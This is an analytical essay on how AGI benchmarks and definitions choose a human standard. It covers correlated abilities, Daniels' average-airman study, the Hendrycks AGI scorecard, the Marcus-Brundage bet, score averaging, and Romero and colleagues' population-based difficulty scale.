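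Mental abilities are not independent. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is the pattern behind the g factor. A correlation expresses how closely two scores go together, from 0 for no such tendency to 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose the ten scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve) and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The share of people above the median on all ten is then exactly 1 in 11:

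1. Draw eleven independent numbers, Z₀ to Z₁₀, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Let a person's score on ability i be Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀)/√2, for i from 1 to 10. Each score again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because all ten scores contain Z₀, every pair has a correlation of 0.5.
3. The median score is 0, so the person is above the median on ability i exactly when Zᵢ is greater than Z₀.
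4. The person is therefore above the median on all ten exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers.
5. Each of the eleven numbers has the same chance of being the smallest, so the probability is 1/11.

With twenty abilities, the same argument gives 1 in 21, while independence gives about 1 in a million.

Raising the pass mark to the top tenth makes the exclusion much more severe. If the abilities are independent, the share who pass all ten is (1/10)¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, so a world of eight billion people would on average contain fewer than one of them. For correlated abilities, the pass mark is 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying by √2 gives 1.812. A person passes on ability i when Zᵢ is greater than Z₀ + 1.812. The share who pass on all ten is

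∫ φ(u) [1 − Φ(u + 1.812)]¹⁰ du ≈ 0.0016,

where u is the value of Z₀, φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The expression in brackets is the chance of passing on one ability for a given u, its tenth power is the chance of passing on all ten, and the integral averages this over everybody. The answer is about 0.16 per cent, or 1 person in 620. That would be roughly 13 million people worldwide.

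The same integral works for lower pass marks.

| Share who pass on each ability | Pass on all ten, if independent | Pass on all ten, if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 |

Far fewer people are excluded when abilities are correlated, but most still are. Even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.8, only about 23 per cent of people would be above the median on all ten. The figure reaches one half only if the correlation is perfect, which would mean that all ten tests rank people identically.

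### The average airman

Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, found something similar in body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), he warned engineers against designing equipment for a man of average dimensions. He chose ten measurements that mattered for clothing from a 1950 survey of 4,063 male flying personnel. He thought measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result.

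Daniels defined average generously, as anyone within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. He then rounded the limits to whole centimetres, which generally widened them a little. For height, the band was 173.95 to 177.95 cm. On most measurements, about 25 to 30 per cent of the men were in the band. He applied the ten measurements one after another, each time keeping only the men who had been average on every measurement so far.

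The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been independent. It comes from multiplying the shares of men whom Daniels counted as average on each measurement.

| Measurement added | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
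| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

The men dropped out more slowly than they would have if body measurements were uncorrelated. After five measurements 28 men remained instead of 6, but nobody was left at the end. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40 per cent of the population.

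*A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* repeated the exercise about seventy years later with two newer databases, one military and one civilian. The results were broadly the same, although a few people passed all ten measurements. The most who passed in any sample was three, all men, in a military sample that combined the sexes. No woman in that sample got past the sixth measurement, because the average of a mixed group describes neither sex well.

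Body measurements are only a partial parallel to mental abilities. Daniels excluded men on both sides of the average, whereas nobody fails an ability test by scoring too high, so his test was much harder to pass. If ten traits all had correlations of 0.5 with each other, about 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, but only about 1 in 220,000 would be within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean on all ten. People can also improve many mental skills with practice, but they can do little to change a measurement such as sleeve length. We therefore can't use the data on airmen to estimate how many people would pass a list of mental tests. The data do show that a description can fit a population on each measurement separately without fitting any one member on all of them.

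### The well-educated adult in ten parts

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed AI standard of this kind in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts mental abilities into broad groups by which test scores tend to go together. They chose ten broad abilities, broke each into narrower ones, and described tasks for testing them. An assessor can run the tests by hand, using any good material available. Each broad ability is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

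| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any later models to the definition's website. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the GPT-5 score to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that some system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

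"Halfway" assumes that a well-educated adult would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues give no total for any person, but their requirements for full marks suggest that very few people would get there:

- On Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles about the missing piece of a pattern, full marks require a score at the 90th percentile or above.
- Speed consists of ten tests, including reaction time and mental arithmetic. On each, the machine must at least equal the average well-educated adult.
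- In science, social science and history, it must be proficient in two subjects each. A top grade in the subject's Advanced Placement exam, a university-level exam for American school pupils, is enough to show this.
- Mathematics includes competition problems in algebra and geometry, undergraduate probability, and calculus with several variables.
- One memory test presents 10 to 20 words and asks for them 48 hours later, with a pass mark of 90 per cent.
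- Visual processing includes making a short video, for example of a grizzly bear catching a fish.

The ten speed tests alone raise almost the same problem as the ten medians. About half of well-educated adults are below average on each test, so if scores on the tests correlate at 0.5, only about 1 in 11 would reach the average on all ten and get full marks for speed. Adding the Raven's requirement reduces the share to about 4 per cent, if its percentiles also refer to well-educated adults. These people would still have to meet the requirements for science, history, calculus and the word list. Often only about a fifth or fewer of the pupils who sit an Advanced Placement exam get the top grade, and most adults have forgotten much of what they learned at school.

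The video task excludes everybody, because no one can produce a video unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that people often need tools to turn complicated mental images into pictures, and they treat the machine's output as a rough proxy for imagination. Even if people could use a camera or animation software, probably well under 1 per cent of well-educated adults would score 100.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure abilities "frequently possessed by well-educated individuals", not the combined abilities of all such people. That is true of most items taken separately, but abilities that are each common can be rare in combination, and a score of 100 requires all of them. They come close to admitting this in their list of limitations, where 100 per cent stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. *Definitional alignment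 before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the standard as requiring parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile, and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fall short, but nearly all well-educated adults would too.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, also helped write a shorter and harder list. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

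They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect ordinary adults to do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The groups appear to follow the order of the list.

| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters | Ordinary adult |
| Do the same for a new novel | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
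| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction | Top human |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | Top human |
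| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Top human |
| Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Top human |

An ordinary adult could do perhaps three or four of these tasks. The third may be too hard, because a later clarification requires the quality of a *New York Times* obituary. A lawyer who also programs very well might reach six. Only six tasks are below the top level, so anyone who reaches eight must do at least two of the last four. Larry McMurtry came closer than most, since he won a Pulitzer for a novel and shared an Oscar for a screenplay, but he would also have needed to write the legal briefs and the 10,000 lines of code. Perhaps nobody alive could do eight.

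Allowing two failures can make a list much easier to pass. In the example of ten medians with correlations of 0.5, the number of abilities on which a person is above the median depends only on where Z₀ ranks among the eleven numbers. Every rank is equally likely, so 3 in 11 people pass on eight or more abilities, compared with 1 in 11 on all ten. Allowing two failures helps far less here, because four of the tasks are out of reach for almost everyone.

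The tasks mix levels because Marcus and Brundage took them from two earlier essays by Marcus, whose criteria they describe as being for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. In *superhuman agi is not nigh*, Marcus listed the obituaries and legal briefs alongside making breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen. He listed the prize-winning work separately, as something that some of the most skilled people do "at least occasionally". The bet left out physical tasks such as making breakfast, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics. This removed several of the tasks that are easier for people but kept the prize-winning work.

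Marcus and Brundage call eight successes "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI, but that doesn't make them a requirement. A person can be fit without winning a marathon, even though winning one is strong evidence of fitness. So the list excludes people who can't do the tasks only if failure counts as evidence against general intelligence.

That distinction mattered when Marcus responded to Huang's announcement of AGI by saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and pointing to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary, objected that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is right about the tasks that require prize-level work, such as Nobel-level discoveries. *A Definition of AGI*, with its detailed profile, would have supported Marcus's complaint better than the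 ten tasks did.

The levels are also a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for machines. Marcus and Brundage put translating proofs among the hardest tasks, but OpenAI had Astra do this for its Navier–Stokes proof. To pass this task in the bet, a system must succeed with all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### Why set such a list for a machine?

These lists can reasonably be defended item by item. An adult who couldn't remember yesterday's conversation or follow a film would have trouble in most jobs. Someone who lists both abilities is not asking for genius, and may never have meant to describe a rare person.

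The combination of abilities also matters more for a machine than for a person. As Todd points out, employers fill most jobs with specialists, not randomly selected people. A lawyer doesn't need to be able to write a screenplay, because the film studio hires someone else. But a company can run copies of one AI model in a law firm, a newspaper and a film studio at the same time, and each employer will compare it with the specialist it would otherwise hire. Someone who wants to know how much of the economy one system could take over therefore has good reason to test it on everything.

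That justifies using the list to measure the range of a machine's abilities, but not calling the standard "human-level", since the machine is being compared with a whole workforce. The requirement that it be one system is also somewhat loose. Marcus and Brundage don't allow ten completely separate systems, but they allow some tailoring, with perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. This is like sending a graduate on a training course before each of ten exams.

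The other part of the defence is that one severe gap can block useful work. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia, so its users would have to explain their work again each time. Developers can partly hide such a gap by giving the system a long record of everything that has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", and say it takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

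Gaps have become harder to describe as models have improved. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. The word "most" leaves room for some weaknesses, but he still found the model well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He wrote that the unevenness was no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts.

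### Averages and weak points

The obvious alternative to requiring every ability is to average each person's scores, so that someone who is slow at arithmetic can make up for it with a good memory. This excludes far fewer people. If the pass mark is the median of people's averages, half of them pass, however many abilities are on the list. *A Definition of AGI* uses this kind of average for its total score, although reaching the maximum requires full marks in every ability.

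The disadvantage of adding up scores is that strengths can hide gaps. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. The speed score adds nine points to the total, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which suits a rule based on the lowest score better than the sum they use. They also warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

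Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to find a middle way with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the separate abilities, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p is 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1.

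| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's final measure | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the current version of the definition gives. The geometric mean of 16 is less reliable, because GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, which makes its true geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, but the result depends on the constant's size. A constant ten times larger would have given about 20. The final measure of 24 also depends on this choice, so it is weak evidence of how far GPT-5 was from human-level intelligence. The general point still holds, because the ordinary average hides the zero in GPT-5's memory score and the stricter ones reveal it.

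Strict scoring lowers the results of machines as well as people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across a family. Comparing them with people would be fair only if people also had to be right every time, since a tired person can get easy questions wrong too.

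Averaging scores and requiring every ability lead to different verdicts less often for people than for machines. Human abilities are correlated, so someone with a middling average is unlikely to score zero on anything. Hendrycks and colleagues note that these correlations may not hold for AI systems, which is one reason they give for weighting the ten abilities equally. A total of 57 could therefore belong to a person who is mediocre at most things or to a machine that is excellent at mathematics but can't form memories.

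A test of human-level intelligence can guard against serious gaps by requiring a low minimum on each ability as well as a certain average. If the minimum for each ability is the level that 99 per cent of people reach, about 93 per cent of people reach it on all ten, assuming the abilities correlate with each other at 0.5. GPT-5 would fail because it scored zero for memory storage.

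## Which people set the standard, and how many must succeed

A minimum that 99 per cent of people reach depends on who counts as "people". Children under two make up about 3 per cent of everyone alive, so no task that involves holding a conversation qualifies if everyone counts. If only adults who finished school count, the minimum might include filling in a form. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, found the same uncertainty in the definitions of AGI that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have published. Researchers have proposed more exact groups, most of which exclude many people.

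### Typical, skilled, schooled and median people

In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom used the phrase "typical human" because they wanted a definition based on behaviour. They avoided the term "human-level", which they thought was elusive and likely to put some respondents off. One expert wrote back about being unable to say what a typical human is, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded the expert to answer. The expert had a point, since the phrase doesn't specify an age, country or level of schooling.

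In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they might have specified whether "most professions" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. The 170 experts who answered their survey gave a median date of 2040 for even odds of a machine that could carry out "most professions", and nobody knows which meaning each of them had in mind. The word "most" in OpenAI's Charter is ambiguous in much the same way.

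Morris and colleagues use percentiles to define the levels in Google DeepMind's scheme. A system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. They count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this rule, a system could reach a high percentile just because most people don't write English.

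The drawback is that "Competent" then means something different for each skill. If a fraction s of adults has a skill, and nobody else can match them, the median skilled adult outperforms a fraction 1 − s/2 of all adults.

| Share of adults with the skill | Rank of the median skilled adult among all adults |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50th percentile |
| 50% | 75th percentile |
| 10% | 95th percentile |
| 1% | 99.5th percentile |

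A machine that is Competent at following a conversation matches an ordinary person, while one that is Competent at reading X-rays matches a radiologist. A machine that is Competent at most things is therefore closer to a staff of specialists than to any one adult. The standard also depends on when a beginner counts as having a skill. If three piano lessons are enough, the median pianist is not very good, so the standard for piano is low.

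Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, require a level of schooling instead of a particular skill. They would give the machine's tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. They want the sample to cover the full range of human abilities, and they require the schooling because real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

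This leaves out children and, in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, about one in five adults aged 25 to 64. Worldwide, it leaves out a far larger share. Many of these people run farms or businesses, so the sample would omit some who cope with real-world situations very well. The sample also has to represent a particular place, and school-leavers in Japan would set different percentiles from those in Mexico.

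Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of the sample that a system beats on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They write that a system above the median on all ten can match the abilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but different people make up the lower half each time. A system exactly at the median on all ten does at least as well on every faculty only as people who are at or below the median on all of them. If the scores correlate at 0.5, that is 1 person in 11, as in the example of ten medians. With the same correlation, a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match about 93 per cent of people on every faculty.

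Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set AGI at roughly the performance of the median individual today. They are mostly interested in what comes after AGI and treat intelligence as a continuum, so they see no need for a sharp threshold. The median individual is the least exclusive standard so far, but a low bar for anything that people have to study. Genewein and colleagues equate it with Competent AGI in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, but that level compares a machine with people who have the relevant skill. A machine that knew no Finnish would match the median person alive, who can't translate a word of it, but would fall short of the median person who can translate Finnish, who does it well. The same is true of thousands of other specialised skills.

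### What a forecast with a high bar answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that compares machines with unusually good professionals. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile employee of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

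A standard set by the top tenth of workers in each non-manual occupation leaves out the other nine in ten, as well as everyone who works with their hands. No human meets it, because nobody is in the top tenth of accountants, translators and software engineers at once.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer was 80 per cent. The institute then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050. Together, the two medians give only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast was 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, which puts that point at about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers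 to the two questions may come from different people.

The survey gives some evidence about when one system could do nearly all desk work better than strong employees at an acceptable price, but not about when a machine will match an ordinary adult. Someone who thinks machines have already matched an ordinary adult could still answer 2050, so the survey doesn't conflict with Legg's even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. The article is also inconsistent about its own standard, since a footnote describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That can be a much stricter standard than beating someone in the top tenth, which in an occupation with a million workers includes 100,000 people, only one of whom is the best.

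Forecasts can also differ when the definitions are nearly the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but the forecast for occupations was 69 years later.

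Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had considered four specific ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have been thinking about employers adopting the machines, though the question told them not to. The form of the question also affected the answers. People asked to name a year for a given probability gave the "every task" milestone even odds of arriving within 17 years, while people asked to name a probability for a given year gave it even odds within 34 years.

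AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. Pooling makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the answers differ because of the wording, but it hides that difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) keeps the definitions separate and notes where a forecast uses a different one. The forecast dates have also become outdated. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof about three years later.

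### Who actually sits the test

A definition of human-level intelligence can specify any group of people, but researchers often test those who are easiest to find. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) report that the review found small samples, convenience samples, different questions for people and machines, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

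*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes how the makers of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, obtained its human scores. For six of the tasks, they hired online workers, trained them on 30 examples, had five workers answer each of 100 test questions, and took the majority answer as the "human" answer. If each worker is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. A machine that scored 90 per cent would then beat every worker but still fall below "human performance". With only 100 questions, the human score could easily be off by five points in either direction.

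*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, used much better qualified people as its standard. It recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The researchers and the AI systems had the same time and computing power, and the same AI model wrote the code for both. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

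When the best attempt sets the bar, the bar tends to rise with the number of people who try. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the expert mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. A better-funded test that recruited more experts would therefore tend to have a higher "expert level", even with the same tasks and equally good experts. Burnell and colleagues avoid the sample maximum because its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

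### A scale made from the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose measuring a task's difficulty by the share of the world's population that succeeds at it, rather than choosing one kind of person as the standard. This share is f(t) in the rule for the floor, the typical adult and the pool, with the whole world as the reference population.

They start from an existing set of scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for rating how much a task demands in 18 respects, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The 18 dimensions fall into three groups:

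- Eleven abilities: attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming and abstracting concepts; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; and spatial reasoning.
- Five fields of knowledge: applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday life.
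- Two other sources of difficulty: how unusual the task is, and its volume, which grows with the time a competent person would need.

Each rubric level has a description and three examples. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people who applied the rubrics agreed well with each other, and the language model GPT-4o gave ratings close to their consensus, so Zhou and colleagues used it to rate 16,108 questions.

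These scales are criterion-referenced, so a score depends on what the test-taker can do, whereas a norm-referenced score such as a percentile also depends on how others perform. Zhou and colleagues define a system's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an older model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and got 62 per cent of the relevant questions right. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would have reduced that percentage to below 40 but left its ability at 4.3.

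The weakness of such scales is that a level in one ability isn't comparable with the same level in another. Level 3 in logic may be a very different achievement from level 3 in social understanding, just as remembering seven numbers can't be compared directly with jumping two metres. Romero and colleagues want to make the levels comparable by tying each to a share of the human population.

### From a share to a level

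If p is the share of the world's people who would succeed at a task, the level of the task is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. Going up one level divides the share who succeed by B. With a base of 10, tasks that between 10 and 100 per cent of people can do are at levels 0 to 1, tasks that 1 to 10 per cent can do are at levels 1 to 2, and so on.

Romero and colleagues also give an older form of the rule, L = log_B(√B/p), which equals ½ − log_B(p) and so adds half a level whatever the base. With B = 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0.5 and one that 10 per cent can do is at level 1.5, so rounding to the nearest whole number puts everything in between at level 1. The extra half doesn't change the difference in level between two tasks, but it can move a task across a threshold, so anyone who reports a level should say which form they used.

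If 3 per cent of people can do a task, its level depends on which formula and base are used. The first formula gives −log₁₀(0.03) = 1.52 with base 10 and −log₃₂(0.03) = 1.01 with base 32. The older form gives 2.02 and 1.51 for the same bases.

The scale can express any of the headcount standards as a level. With a base of 10, a task that exactly half of the world can do is at level 0.30, and a task that only one person in eight billion can do is at level 9.9. Before calling a machine human-level, someone still has to choose which level between those two counts as human-level.

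Using the whole world removes the bias towards students and online workers in rich countries. But Romero and colleagues acknowledge that their population includes babies and old people with cognitive decline, so it may be easier for machines to match than a sample of healthy, educated adults. India and China also make up a large share of it, and small countries have little effect on the standard.

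### Estimating what the world would score

Nobody has given a reasoning test to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues took results from five existing sources and used language models to estimate how everyone else would have done. They used only questions that need no pictures.

| Source | Who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
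| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14, in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a free test of reasoning | Mostly young English speakers, plus small Chinese and German samples | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of Britain and the United States | 401 |

One PISA question gives the formula n/P = 140 for men, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a pace in metres. Pupils have to work out how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. In the sample, 19 per cent of pupils got it right.

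Romero and colleagues gave five language models the question, the 19 per cent and a description of the pupils. They asked each model what percentage of all people would succeed in 2025, taking account of age, health, access to education and how much adults forget after leaving school. They used 27 versions of the wording. If a model answered 10 per cent, the question would be at level 1 with a base of 10.

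No one knows how the whole world would do on a question, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller problem. They told the models how one group had done on a question, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. The models' average errors were 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

The simplest alternative to these models is to make no adjustment and assume that everyone did as well as the group. This gives an average error of 0.068 on ICAR, about twice that of the models, and 0.129 on TIMSS, about the same as the best model. The unadjusted results also followed the overall order of difficulty on TIMSS better, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.53 to 0.71 for the models. The models therefore did not improve on the unadjusted results on TIMSS, the test with the greater variety of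 countries. The problem was also easier than the real one, because each group was part of the total the models had to estimate.

On TIMSS, the correlation between the models' estimates and the actual results was 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. For a cluster that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, or almost no relation. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. Even if they are right, most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries, and the models have to estimate their results.

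The models' estimates for the world's population also differed. On a small set of TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' results by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. Romero and colleagues count DeepSeek's closeness as accuracy, but an estimate close to the pupils' results isn't necessarily better, because the world's population may do much worse than schoolchildren on school questions. If half of the pupils got a question right and each model's estimate for the world were lower by that model's average difference, DeepSeek's estimate would put the question at about level 0.4, and the other models' estimates would put it at about level 1.2.

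### When one level means almost nothing

The original rule of thumb used a base of 10 for every dimension. To check it, Romero and colleagues took the questions on which a dimension was the main difficulty, plotted their estimated difficulty against their rubric level, and fitted a straight line. If the slope is m, the base is 10ᵐ. They combined some of the 18 dimensions into broader groups.

The last two columns below apply L = −log_B(p) to the fitted bases.

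| Main difficulty | Fitted base | Level of a task that 3% can do | Share who can do a level 5 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 1.0 | 1 in 33 million |
| Attention | 17.19 | 1.2 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 1.8 | 1 in 13,500 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 2.2 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Forming concepts | 3.17 | 3.0 | 1 in 320 |
| Unusualness | 2.99 | 3.2 | 1 in 240 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 6.3 | 1 in 16 |
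| Comprehension | 1.60 | 7.5 | 1 in 10 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 15.2 | 1 in 3 |

Metacognition here means managing one's own thinking. For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, so people did better on questions that the rubric rated as harder. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having few questions at the upper levels.

They describe the bases for comprehension and spatial reasoning as about 1. If a base were exactly 1, dividing by it would change nothing, so people would be as likely to succeed at level 5 as at level 1. The formula would also be undefined, because there are no logarithms to base 1. When a base is near 1, a task's level on the rubric is almost no guide to how many people can do it.

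A small base also magnifies errors. If the true share for a task is 4 per cent and the estimate is 3 per cent, the error adds 0.08 of a level when the base is 32, but 1.24 levels when the base is 1.26. The lines also don't start at the same point as the formula. Under the formula, everyone succeeds at level 0, but the line for spatial reasoning implies that only about 3 per cent of people would succeed even at level 1.

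Romero and colleagues conclude that the upper levels for comprehension and spatial reasoning are too easy, and suggest moving some of them down and writing harder examples for levels 4 and 5. This might work, but the school tests may also be the wrong source for hard questions. A school learns almost nothing from a question that only one pupil in 100,000 can answer, so its tests are unlikely to include one.

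Tasks with known human results can still share a common unit without a rubric, because each step of −log₁₀(p) always means a tenfold drop in the number of people who succeed. The rubrics matter because most AI benchmarks have no human results, and Romero and colleagues hope to work out the share of people who would succeed from the rubric level alone. This may be roughly possible for knowledge but isn't yet for comprehension, so the claim of one scale for all 18 dimensions is premature.

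### Measuring feet in feet

Romero and colleagues argue that a scale of ability defined by how people perform can still be used to measure people, although this looks circular. They compare it to taking the world's average foot as a unit of length and using it to measure people's feet, then other objects such as tables. The result would be trivial only for the average foot, which would measure exactly one unit, and informative for everything else.

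This is a good reply to the simple objection. A unit can be based on the things it measures, as long as someone sets its value and doesn't change it afterwards. James Watt did much the same when he rated engines in horsepower.

The comparison with length has limits, though. Measuring in hands instead of feet leaves the order of objects by length the same, but choosing a different population can change the order of tasks by difficulty as well as the size of the unit. A puzzle in Portuguese is easier than the same puzzle in Danish for the world as a whole, because more people speak Portuguese, but it is much harder for people in Copenhagen.

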